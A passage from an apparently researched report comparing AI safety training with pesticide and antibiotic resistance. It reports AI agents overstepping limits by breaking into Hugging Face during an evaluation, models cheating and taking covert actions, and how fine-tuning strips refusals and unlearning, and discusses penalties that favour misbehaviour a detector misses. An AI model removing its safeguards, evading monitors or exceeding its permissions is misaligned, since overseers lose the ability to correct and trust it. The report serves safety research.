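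Their main experiment uses questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model first learns all of them and then unlearns ten. The test is whether it can still give the full name of an author born in a certain city on a certain date. For the further training, Yoon and colleagues prepared two sets of data. One concerns the forgotten authors but asks about other things, such as where a named author was born. The other asks for full names in the same wording as the test, but about different authors. They measured the similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

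Sim(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) = 1 − *d* / max(|*s*<sub>1</sub>|, |*s*<sub>2</sub>|)

Here *d* is the number of changes and |*s*| is the length of a sentence. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one change and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. The questions with the same wording averaged 0.45 in similarity to the test questions, and the questions on the same authors averaged 0.23.

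Under all three unlearning methods, training on the same wording brought back more of the names than training on the same authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, training on the same wording restored the names within a few updates, while training on the same authors recovered none.

The names return because unlearning mainly suppressed the words that come before them. Nearly all the answers to the full-name questions begin with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had raised the model's loss on the stock phrases much more than its loss on the names. When the researchers supplied the start of each answer, the model completed about 90% of the answers correctly. Training on other authors in the same wording restores the stock phrase, and the model then gives the name.

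Yoon and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier benchmark that had found topic to be decisive. Its datasets differed in size, so the more relevant ones had also given the model more updates. With equal numbers of updates, most of the difference disappeared, and in a test on Harry Potter even meaningless placeholder text brought back about as much unlearned knowledge as text about the character. This is good evidence against topic mattering, but weaker evidence that form matters, because the benchmark's similarity scores all fall in a narrow range, between 0.18 and 0.23.

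The same paper compares unlearning with refusal-style training on the invented authors. Models trained to answer that they didn't know, or trained through preference tuning to decline, stopped giving the names sooner than the unlearned models. They also recovered almost completely within a few steps of further training on the same wording, while the unlearned models recovered less. The experiment used harmless invented facts and a model with seven billion weights, so the results may not carry over to refusals of dangerous requests.

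### Masking and removal

The leading explanation for these results is that training often masks an ability without removing it. During pretraining, a model learns about harmful subjects and learns to recognise them as harmful. On this view, refusal training connects that recognition to the words of a refusal, a connection Guo and colleagues call routing. Later training can disturb this connection without affecting the knowledge or the recognition.

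If this is right, a model that has stopped refusing should still be able to tell which requests are harmful. Yong and Bach tested this by asking three of their reasoning models to classify the requests as safe or unsafe, and each was right 95% to 99% of the time. When they strengthened the internal activity associated with seeing a request as harmful, just after the model had made an excuse, the model went back to refusing more often.

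Guo and colleagues looked for the refusal inside the Llama model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can decode the activity at any layer as though it were the last, to see which words the model is leaning towards. The measure is the margin between the best-scoring refusal word and the best-scoring compliance word:

*m* = max(refusal scores) − max(compliance scores)

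Before the harmless fine-tuning, the margin became positive towards the end of the network. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal signal was still present, with refusal scores rising through the middle and later layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher, so the margin stayed negative.

Two of their other results are less convincing. They copied the last layer's activity from the refusing model into the fine-tuned one, which recovered 96.9% of the refusal margin, and concluded that the last layer is the main cause of the change. But a model computes its output directly from the last layer's activity, so copying it would restore most of the margin wherever the damage had occurred. They also used the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to measure how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. After the fine-tuning, this sensitivity was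 11.2 times higher in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. Such gradients tend to be larger when an answer is less probable, so some of the increase may only reflect that the model had become less likely to refuse. That wouldn't explain why sensitivity rose only in the final layers and kept falling in the middle ones.

Refusals also come back easily. Ten examples of refusing harmful requests were enough to reduce the rate of unsafe answers to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This suggests that the refusal behaviour had survived in some form, although the evidence would be stronger with a control model that had never learned to refuse.

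Refusal may be so fragile partly because much of it depends on the first few words of the answer. Guo and colleagues started the fine-tuned Llama model's answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and let it continue, without changing any weights. In the version with about 10,000 extra refusals, unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version with only 256, they fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words were far from sufficient there. The reasoning models fit this explanation less well, because they often begin by recognising that a request is harmful and change course several sentences later.

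Masking seems to be common in unlearning too. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) applied representation misdirection to Qwen models to suppress facts about geography. The models edited at the deepest point in the network became much worse at picking the right way to complete a sentence. Yet when the researchers asked about each candidate answer separately and compared how strongly the model favoured "yes", the correct answer came first every time. The edits also damaged unrelated abilities beyond the limits that Proud and Fram had set.

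A second geography experiment in the same paper shows how easy it is to overestimate what such a result reveals about hidden knowledge. Models that refused all 159 test questions still picked the right answer from a list about 91% of the time when the list included it. But a much smaller model had written the lists, and over the full set of questions, its most frequent answer was right about as often as the refusing models' choice.

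### Suppressions that held

Masking can be avoided. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the full-name questions in the forget set in many ways, so that unlearning could no longer succeed by suppressing a single stock phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, further training in the original wording brought back none of the names. Supplying the start of the answer no longer worked either. The model also kept more of what it was meant to keep, averaging 0.31 on the other authors instead of 0.16. Because the original wording bore little resemblance to the reworded questions, further training on data closer to them might be a harder test.

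The anti-scheming training in o4-mini also lasted well. So did PEARL, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, which kept broadly harmful advice rare even after training on thousands more examples of insecure code. Guo and colleagues' table of results also includes durable cases. With LoRA, for example, the ordinary Qwen model rose only from 7.3% to 9.1% after training on 5,000 harmless examples.

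LoRA doesn't always preserve suppression, however. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA brought back unlearned names faster than full fine-tuning did. LoRA may disturb a refusal less when a customer isn't trying to remove it, yet still restore a particular set of facts efficiently. The two methods also used different learning rates, at least in Guo and colleagues' experiments, so it's hard to attribute the results to the method alone.

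Whether a safeguard appears to work can depend on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. *AsFT* (2025) proposes a way to keep fine-tuning within a safe region of the weights. It reports that two earlier defences, which add safety data, did well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful answers rose rapidly outside that range. The new method worked over a wider range. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits how often fine-tuning may make an answer less safe, whereas most methods control only the average. It reports fewer such cases than with standard methods. Both techniques need the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning, so they suit developers and honest customers.

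A change made at a very low learning rate may be lost when the model is saved. Developers usually train with more precise numbers than they release, and rounding can cancel a small update. Near a weight of 0.0123, the values available in a common release format are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.00001 rounds back to the old value, while one of 0.0001 survives. Proud and Fram used eight examples to retrain a model that had lost some of its skill in the programming language Perl. At the lowest learning rate, 82% of the recovered skill disappeared when they tested the model in the lower precision. At rates at least ten times higher, nearly all of it remained. Unlearning done with small updates can be lost in the same way, so a developer needs to test the version that people will use.

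The effect of model size is harder to judge. Yong and Bach saw high rates of unsafe answers across the whole range they tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, so being larger gave no obvious protection. But the models also came from different companies and had different training, so the study doesn't isolate size. The effect of longer training is also uncertain. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that one group found slightly fewer harmful answers after five passes through the data than after one, while another found that harm generally increased with more passes. Most such experiments are a single run with fixed settings, and different judges may score the same answer differently. We can be confident that harmless training sometimes destroys refusal, but much less confident about how often this happens in ordinary commercial use.

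### Deliberate removal

The results are much more consistent when someone is trying to remove a safeguard. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on a small set of harmful examples, which raised the share of its answers with the worst harmfulness score from 1.8% to 91.8%. A company that runs such a service can at least inspect the data and test the resulting model. But for an open-weight model, the safeguard has to be in the weights and withstand whatever people do to them.

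*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) lists several of the many ways researchers have tried to build in this tamper resistance, including adding noise to the model's internal representations of harmful material and training the model to stay safe when its weights are disturbed. The paper proposes making it hard to teach a model a forbidden ability in the first place, while keeping the model useful for everything else.

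Such methods have tended to perform worse in independent tests than their developers claimed. Casper and colleagues report that developers often describe their defences as withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When a separate team tested the defences, the best ones lasted for several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and those that lasted longer usually damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so it isn't clear that any current method would seriously hinder a determined person. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data seems to have a longer-lasting effect, at least for whole fields of technical knowledge.

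Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, published tests in November 2026 that suggest little had changed by then. They wanted a method that would remove an ability from a finished model, survive tampering and leave neighbouring skills intact. As stand-ins for dangerous abilities, they tried to remove harmless ones, such as writing Perl, from models with up to eight billion weights. None of the methods they tried met all three conditions.

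The Perl experiments show why the conditions conflict. Editing every layer of the network at once made performance collapse suddenly. In one run, the share of programming problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps. That leaves almost no chance to stop at the right moment, and related skills often suffered before Perl had declined far enough. Editing a single layer was gentler, and in all five runs the researchers found a point where Perl had declined by at least half and the other measured skills were still within their limits. But after training on eight examples, all five models regained at least half of the lost performance.

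Training a model to resist one kind of tampering also failed to protect it against another. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing when somebody edits out the internal direction associated with refusal. These models still refused in at least 89% of cases after this edit, while models with ordinary refusal training refused in none. Fine-tuning had removed the refusals of both kinds of model by the first check, after eight steps. A developer who tests only the attack the defence was built for could easily conclude that the model is safe to release.

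*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly describes the leading unlearning methods as obscuring hazardous knowledge without removing it, and cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke them. Some researchers hope to replace such tests with mathematical guarantees of a model's safety, but nobody has yet demonstrated one on a frontier model.

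## Whether training selects in the way a pesticide does

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, three conditions are sufficient for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their differences, and some leave more offspring than others. None of these requires DNA, and *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, discusses how far AI development meets them. The comparison with pesticides also requires that the method of control itself favours whatever escapes it.

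How many of the premises hold depends on the kind of training.

| Premise | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Populations of models or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Not needed, because the trainer supplies the answers | Different answers to the same prompt | Different weights, instructions or stored text |
| Inheritance | Each update starts from the previous weights | Each update starts from the previous weights | Copies keep their parent's weights or instructions |
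| Differential reproduction | No | Only in the mathematics, as rewarded answers become more probable | Yes, if successful models get copied more |
| A control that favours escape | Rarely | If a penalty is still in force and misses some cases | If a test decides which models get copied |

Differential reproduction is the hardest premise to apply to a single model, which leaves no offspring while it trains. But not all biologists think natural selection requires reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if nothing in it reproduces. For this report, it is more useful to ask whether the same arithmetic describes both training and selection by a pesticide.

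### The odds equation

Suppose that type *i* makes up a share *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of a population and has fitness *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, its average number of surviving offspring. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) gives the standard equation for its share in the next generation:

*x*<sub>*i*</sub>′ = *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>

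This is the replicator equation. Dividing the equation for a resistant type R by the one for a susceptible type S cancels the sum:

*x*<sub>R</sub>′ / *x*<sub>S</sub>′ = (*x*<sub>R</sub> / *x*<sub>S</sub>) × (*f*<sub>R</sub> / *f*<sub>S</sub>)

Each generation therefore multiplies the odds of resistance by the relative fitness of resistant insects. If a spraying kills 90% of susceptible insects and no resistant ones, that relative fitness is 10.

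A model's probabilities of giving each possible answer also add up to 1, like shares of a population. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that drawing an action from a set of probabilities is equivalent to picking an individual at random from a population with those shares. Many reinforcement-learning methods raise the average reward while limiting how far the probabilities move in one update. In an idealised version, the update maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old. The solution is

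π<sub>new</sub>(*y*) ∝ π<sub>old</sub>(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where π(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* and *r*(*y*) is its reward. The odds between two answers multiply by exp((*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)/β), so exp(*r*/β) takes the place of fitness.

The match goes beyond notation. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, becomes a replicator equation in continuous time if it is given the true value of each action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the replicator equation more generally as the limit of standard learning rules as their steps become very small.

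Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't quite follow it, though. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) considers a system that gives each option *i* a score η<sub>*i*</sub> and converts the scores into probabilities *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. Under gradient ascent,

dη<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = *w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*)

where *r̄* is the average reward. For a rare behaviour, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is close to zero, so the score hardly moves however large the reward would be. Take two behaviours whose rewards differ by 1, with the better-rewarded one starting at one in a million. The replicator equation brings them to even odds in about 14 units of training time, and plain gradient ascent takes about 500,000. A variant called natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the probabilities, restores the replicator equation.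 Neither figure predicts what a real network will do, because behaviours in a network share weights and training on a common behaviour can raise a rare one.

### How rarity protects a model, and when it stops

The idealised update also adjusts the probability of every possible answer, including those the model has never produced. Suppose suppression has left a behaviour with odds of one in a million, and each update multiplies those odds by ten, which requires a reward advantage of about 2.3β. The odds rise to one in 100,000 after the first update and one in 10,000 after the second, and are even after six.

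In practice, the training program can reward only the answers it samples. If it samples 10,000 per update, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.01

The behaviour therefore takes about 100 updates, on average, to appear for the first time. If its odds rise tenfold only in updates where it appears, it needs about 116 updates to reach even odds, most of them spent waiting for the first sample. A pesticide has no such delay, because it reaches most of the insects in the field. A field of ten million insects with the same share of resistant ones would contain about ten of them at the first spraying.

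Measured suppression seldom makes a behaviour this rare. Even PEARL, the most durable method in the tests on gpt-oss-20b, left the model cheating on 2.0% of the relevant questions, or about 200 in every 10,000. After anti-scheming training, o4-mini's 0.3% rate of covert actions would mean 30 in every 10,000. Rarity gives these models little protection if later training includes situations that bring out the behaviour and also rewards it.

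Supervised fine-tuning bypasses the protection altogether, because the trainer supplies the answer and the model doesn't have to produce it. In the same simple system of scores, training on an example of behaviour *i* gives

dη<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = 1 − *w*<sub>*i*</sub>

When a model is trained on examples of a behaviour, the push towards that behaviour is strongest when it is rarest. A behaviour that starts at one in a million reaches even odds with its alternative in about 7 units of training time. This helps explain why a small set of harmful examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in 2023. The nearest equivalent in farming would be releasing resistant insects into the field.

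A whole answer can also be rare only because its opening is rare, as with the names in Yoon and colleagues' unlearning experiments. If suppression has reduced the opening's probability to one in a million, but the model would still produce the rest 90% of the time after that opening, an example only has to make the opening likely again.

### Whether the control favours escape

DDT selects for resistant insects by killing susceptible ones. In a model, suppression training has usually ended by the time the suppressed behaviour returns, so no penalty is then selecting for ways to evade it.

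Harmless fine-tuning is the clearest case of suppressed behaviour returning without being selected for. Training on 100 ordinary instructions and answers undid most of the refusals in Guo and colleagues' Llama model, although nothing in the data rewarded helping with harmful requests. Refusal collapsed as a side effect of changes to weights that it shared with other behaviour. A better biological comparison may be a trait that fades after a breeder stops selecting for it and starts selecting for something else. If so, strategies that reduce the advantage of resistant individuals would not help, because there would be no such advantage to reduce, but continuing to select for the wanted trait still could.

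The pesticide comparison fits much better when a penalty continues during reinforcement learning. Suppose that a behaviour earns a reward *r*, that a detector catches it with probability *d*, and that each detection costs λ. Its average reward is *r* − λ*d*. If two variants of the behaviour differ only in how often the detector catches them, the idealised update multiplies the odds of the less detectable one by

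exp(λ(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)/β)

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, each update increases the frequency of a variant that the detector never catches more than sevenfold relative to one that it always catches. The penalty reduces the forms of the behaviour that the detector catches, as a spray kills susceptible insects, but it favours the forms that the detector misses. The sampling limit still applies, so training cannot reward an undetectable variant until it appears in a sample.

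### Selection among copies

Reproduction is less of a metaphor for populations of models, because developers and customers copy some models, fine-tune the copies and abandon others. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this with copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. All the copies face the same circumstances, and only those that choose the rewarded action reproduce.

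If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, the line of copies grows fastest in the long run when 80% of them pursue the task and 20% observe the rule. If they all pursued the task, they would die out the first time the environment rewarded the rule. Selection among copies can therefore preserve a minority behaviour that training one agent for the highest average reward would eliminate. This depends on all the copies facing the same circumstances, because if each faced its own independently, always pursuing the task would be best.

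Learning and selection can also produce identical results in this model. An agent that starts with no preference and learns from experience pursues the task with probability

*f* = (1 + *k*) / (2 + *n*)

where *n* is the number of times it has met the situation and *k* is how often the environment rewarded the task. Now replace this agent with many lines of copies, each with a fixed probability of pursuing the task, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selection changes the population's average in exactly the same way, although no individual learns anything.

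Brennan and colleagues then take a learning agent that has always seen the rule rewarded and train it with rewards for the task alone. If the agent has had 100 lessons in observing the rule, it takes 100 opposing lessons before it breaks the rule at least half the time. But someone who checks one decision per opposing lesson will more likely than not have seen a violation after 12. If the agent has had 1,000 original lessons, it takes 1,000 opposing lessons to reach the first point and 37 to reach the second. Ten times as much original training therefore delays frequent rule-breaking tenfold, but delays the first observed violation only about threefold.

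These figures assume that the agent remembers every lesson equally. An agent that moves a tenth of the way towards each new lesson reverses after at most seven opposing lessons, however long its original training. Real networks sometimes seem to forget in a similar way. Training on about 10,000 extra refusals gave Guo and colleagues' Llama model little protection against full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The comparison is loose because the harmless examples did not teach the opposite of refusal, but we would have expected far more protection if every lesson counted equally.

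### Chassang's farming game

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies whether competing AI agents can keep serving humans. In the paper's game, some agents grow barley and others grow hops. They must trade to make beer, then decide how much to send to humans and how much to invest in taking over new farms. A new farm inherits the rules of the farm that took it over.

An agent that simply shares loses this competition. If it sends half its beer to humans, a selfish agent with the same output invests twice as much. The ratio of selfish to sharing farms doubles each time the whole population turns over, so selfish farms grow from one in a thousand to half the population after about ten turnovers.

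Agents could refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't share. But an agent that shares and drops the refusal rule loses nothing, because nobody checks for that rule, and it may gain some trades. As more agents drop it, selfish ones can trade again. Adding a rule against partners who don't enforce sharing creates the same problem for the new rule, and Chassang proves that any finite series of such rules can be lost one by one, starting with the last. A rule that refers to itself works better. If agents refuse every partner who lacks their full set of rules, including this one, a rare deviant can trade only with other deviants and soon dies out. For agents that share half their beer, this works as long as deviants make up less than a third of the population.

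Repeated mutation eventually defeats this rule as well, because in a small population several deviants can arise close together. When mutations are very rare, the long-run share of enforcers in a population of *N* agents that send a fraction *s* of their beer to humans is

(1 − *s*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> / (1 + (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>)

With *N* = 10 and *s* = 0.5, this is about 0.2%. The proposed remedy is "pragmatic" enforcement, in which agents share and exclude others only when they form a large majority, and otherwise behave selfishly enough to survive. In the simplest version of the model, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time.

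Chassang also ran the game with an OpenAI language model, GPT-6 Luna, making the decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced each round. All farms in a run started with the same written rules. The alignment share is the percentage of beer that went to humans, averaged over ten runs.

| Starting rules | Alignment share | Total beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
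|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist: share at least half | 13.93% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer: also refuse partners who don't share | 21.64% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer: also refuse partners who don't enforce | 26.68% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer: adjust to what others do | 33.00% | 4,334 | 77% |

The order agrees with the theory, but sharing declined over time under every set of rules. In the last 20 rounds, sharing averaged about 6% for the altruists and the two stricter kinds of enforcer. Norm enforcers sent humans hardly more beer than ordinary enforcers did, because they refused so many trades that they made less beer.

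Selection probably wasn't the only cause of the decline. In each round, the program rewrote one principle from scratch on about a quarter of the farms, and every agent then revised its rules to include what it had learned about seeds. The list had room for only ten principles, so useful farming knowledge could displace commitments to humans even if every farm had been equally successful. The main comparison varied only the starting rules, so it can't separate this drift from selection. A version that gave new farms to random owners would help separate them.

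Chassang compares the game with an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Official reports don't suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. They spread techniques and reasons for joining the attack through a shared message board, so ideas reproduced and agents did not. Bacteria do something similar when they pass resistance genes to one another on small rings of DNA. (Chassang also draws lessons from antibiotics about weak exposure and about keeping some models in reserve.)

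### When tests do the selecting

An alignment test can favour harmful traits that escape it, as a pesticide can favour resistance, if developers keep the models that pass and build on them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represents each model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has a true value, which may be harmful, and a signal, which determines how well it scores on the test. A deceptive belief is one that is harmful but scores well, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. A model's chance of becoming a parent of the next generation is proportional to exp(β*F*), where *F* is its test score. This has the same exponential form as the reinforcement-learning update, but here a larger β means stronger selection.

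When the test score is unrelated to true value, a quarter of the beliefs should be deceptive at the start, and the share after selection averaged about 35%. When the score and true value were perfectly correlated, the final share was zero. In another version, only 10% of beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, and the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%. Comparing those two figures overstates the rise, because the final count includes every harmful belief with a good score, including some from the other clusters.

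Eicher treats fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint as inheritance and further training as mutation. Random changes to beliefs between generations greatly raised test scores but not true value. On its own, retargeting the tests at common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered true value. Making the evaluators steadily better at recognising true value reduced deception by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining all three reduced deception by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant loss in test scores. The beliefs in these simulations act independently and have fixed values, so the percentages don't carry over to real models. More generally, repeated selection can spread any trait that the test doesn't distinguish from good behaviour.

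### Selective breeding as a better comparison

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would select for selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development looks more like domestication. An animal usually counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet it has produced many docile and obedient dogs, because aggressive dogs were less likely to leave offspring.

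Boudry and Friederich also say that AI development is less Darwinian than most biological evolution. Engineers choose many of the variations with some idea of their effects, make large changes at once, and borrow improvements from unrelated systems. This weakens the expectation that selection will produce selfishness, but it doesn't make the result safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) predicts that selection by users will favour flattery over domination, in which case successful breeding would have produced the fault.

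Hendrycks had anticipated part of this argument, noting that selecting against selfish traits could make a system less competitive and that other developers might still build more selfish ones. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) raises a different objection. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures even when humans fully control the breeding.

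This objection matters for suppression because a breeder who looks only at answers will keep models that hide an ability along with those that have lost it. Boudry and Friederich consider a related worry, that an AI system might understand what people are selecting for and conceal its motives. They reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this. Eicher's simulations suggest that a harmful trait can spread without such selfishness, simply because it scores well on the test.

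The two sides agree about what would happen without human control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that natural selection can produce selfish and aggressive creatures in software as well as in nature. Müller and colleagues had already distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). They and Boudry disagree mainly about how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but want measurable criteria for when a system has moved from a breeder scenario to an ecosystem one.

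Selective breeding seems a better comparison than pesticide use for a developer's own updates, because the developer chooses the data and rewards and decides which version to keep. With an open-weight model, many people act as breeders, and some of them want the traits that the original developer suppressed. The pesticide comparison remains useful where a penalty, monitor or test consistently favours the behaviour it fails to catch.

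### Differences that affect the strategies

Several strategies for Bt crops depend on susceptible insects mating with resistant ones. If the resistance gene is recessive, it protects an insect only when both copies are the resistant version, so the toxin can still kill the offspring of these pairings. Nothing in the training of a single model corresponds to mating, so leaving some examples or situations untreated would have to work in another way.

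Training is also directed. Each update changes the model's weights in a way calculated to improve the result, whereas mutations arise by chance and a useful one may be slow to appear. A trainer with suitable examples can therefore restore a behaviour without waiting for it to occur by chance, or teach it to a model that never had it. Developers have the same advantage when they repair a safeguard, as Guo and colleagues did with ten examples of refusal.

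A developer can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at one point in training, and return to it if an update brings back a suppressed behaviour. This may undo the change completely, at least if the developer hasn't yet released the weights. Early detection is therefore more useful to a developer than to a farmer, who can't bring back last year's susceptible insects.

Finally, some people remove a model's safeguards on purpose, whereas farmers want their pesticide to keep working, even if they may breed resistance by accident. Someone who wants an open-weight model to misbehave can choose the examples and training settings that restore the suppressed behaviour fastest, and can try again after a failure. A strategy that keeps an unwanted behaviour rare may slow its return during a developer's updates without hindering someone who writes the training examples by hand.

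## How strong the pressure should be

If a control favours whatever escapes it, a stronger control might make matters worse. Doctors have mostly taken the opposite view. Alexander Fleming's advice in 1945 was "if you use penicillin, use enough", and many still recommend the highest dose a patient can tolerate. Resistance mutations arise when microbes multiply, so a treatment that leaves fewer survivors also produces fewer mutants. A high dose may kill partly resistant microbes too. (Bt crops rely on a high dose for a related reason, which involves mating.)

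The argument against using the strongest treatment is that it gives resistant microbes the greatest advantage. Resistant microbes are often present before treatment, but susceptible microbes limit their growth by using the same resources and by provoking an immune response that attacks both. Killing the susceptible microbes lets the resistant ones multiply, which biologists call competitive release.

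### Why a middling dose is often the worst

The two arguments describe different steps in the same process, and Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, combine them in one model. The probability that resistance emerges in a patient given dose *c* is about 1 − e<sup>−*H*(*c*)</sup>, where the hazard *H* has two parts:

*H*(*c*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*a*</sup> λ(*s*) π(*s*) d*s* − *n* ln(1 − π(0))

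The integral covers mutants that arise during treatment, which lasts for a time *a*. At time *s*, new mutants appear at rate λ(*s*), and each has a probability π(*s*) of multiplying instead of dying out. The last term covers the *n* resistant microbes present at the start. A higher dose leaves fewer susceptible microbes, which lowers λ because fewer can mutate, but raises π because fewer compete with the mutants.

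Suppose a low dose allows five mutants to arise, each with a 2% chance of escaping extinction. The hazard is 0.1 and the probability of resistance is about 10%. If a high dose allows only one mutant but raises its chance of escape to 50%, the hazard is 0.5 and the probability of resistance is 39%. But if the high dose also suppresses the mutant, cutting its chance of escape to 1%, the probability of resistance falls to 1%.

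Competition keeps resistant microbes rare when no drug is used, and nothing grows at an unlimited dose, so the hazard of resistance must peak somewhere in between. Patients can take only doses within the therapeutic window, from the smallest that works to the largest they can tolerate. If the hazard has a single peak, the safest dose is always at one end of that window. Day and Read's models never produced more than one peak, and they call this pattern arguably the most robust finding in the experimental literature, though they don't prove that it always holds.

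Whether a high or low dose is better can depend on how much drug the resistant strain can withstand. Day and Read simulated an infection 5,000 times at each dose, in two versions that differed only in this respect. The high dose was better when the largest dose the patient could tolerate suppressed the resistant strain, and the low dose was better when it didn't. In the second version, high doses led to few but very large outbreaks of resistant microbes, while low doses led to more outbreaks, most of them too small to matter clinically. An earlier model seemed to support high doses, but it defined failure as the presence of a single resistant microbe, so it left out the growth that follows.

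Fleming's rule is clearly right when a tolerable dose can stop every strain, as combination therapy evidently does for HIV in patients who take it reliably. The dispute is about infections where no tolerable dose can.

The best dose for one patient may also be wrong for a community. Scire, Hozé and Uecker (2019), in *Aggressive or moderate drug therapy for infectious diseases?*, added transmission between patients to a slightly modified version of Day and Read's model. In some cases, a low dose minimised the risk of resistance within each patient but increased it across the population. Milder treatment can prolong an infection, giving it more time to spread to other patients, in whom resistance can also arise.

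### Malaria in mice

In *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013) tested competitive release in mice. In one experiment, they infected each mouse with about ten resistant malaria parasites and a million susceptible ones. In the other, they added about 25 resistant parasites when the susceptible ones were near their peak, a ratio of roughly one to 100 million. Treatment with the drug pyrimethamine began on day 6. Some mice received a single dose of 4 mg/kg (light treatment) or 8 mg/kg (moderate), and others received 8 mg/kg a day for five or seven days (aggressive). The analysis covers 61 of the 72 mice, because some died and some infections failed to establish.

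In untreated mice, the resistant parasites barely reached detectable numbers, and mice that received more drug had more of them. The estimated chance of these parasites infecting a mosquito was negligible after light treatment and 162 times higher after aggressive treatment. Huijben and colleagues calculated this from the parasites' transmission stages in the blood, without using mosquitoes. All treated mice did better than untreated ones, but aggressive treatment made them no healthier than light treatment did.

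These experiments could not test whether high doses prevent resistance from arising, because every mouse received resistant parasites at the start. In *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential*, Pollitt, Huijben and colleagues (2014) studied both stages with another drug, artesunate, starting with susceptible parasites. None survived in the 15 mice treated with 16, 32 or 64 mg/kg, but at 8 mg/kg enough survived in two of five mice to start new infections. The researchers bred these survivors while raising the dose in steps, until their descendants could survive 64 mg/kg.

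They then put resistant and susceptible parasites in the same animals. Raising the dose from 4 to 16 mg/kg produced nearly seven times as many resistant transmission stages, which they estimated would infect 50% more mosquitoes, and did not improve the animals' health. The high dose was therefore better before resistance existed and worse afterwards, as we would expect from Day and Read's model.

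### Doses too low to cure

The low dose in this debate still has to treat the disease, but far smaller amounts can select for resistance without curing anyone. Gullberg, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Selection of Resistant Bacteria at Very Low Antibiotic Concentrations*, grew susceptible and resistant strains together for up to 80 generations and tracked their proportions. Depending on the drug and the mutation, the resistant bacteria's share began to grow at between 1/4 and 1/230 of the minimum inhibitory concentration, the lowest that stops susceptible bacteria from growing. Researchers had generally assumed that antibiotics select for resistance only above that concentration.

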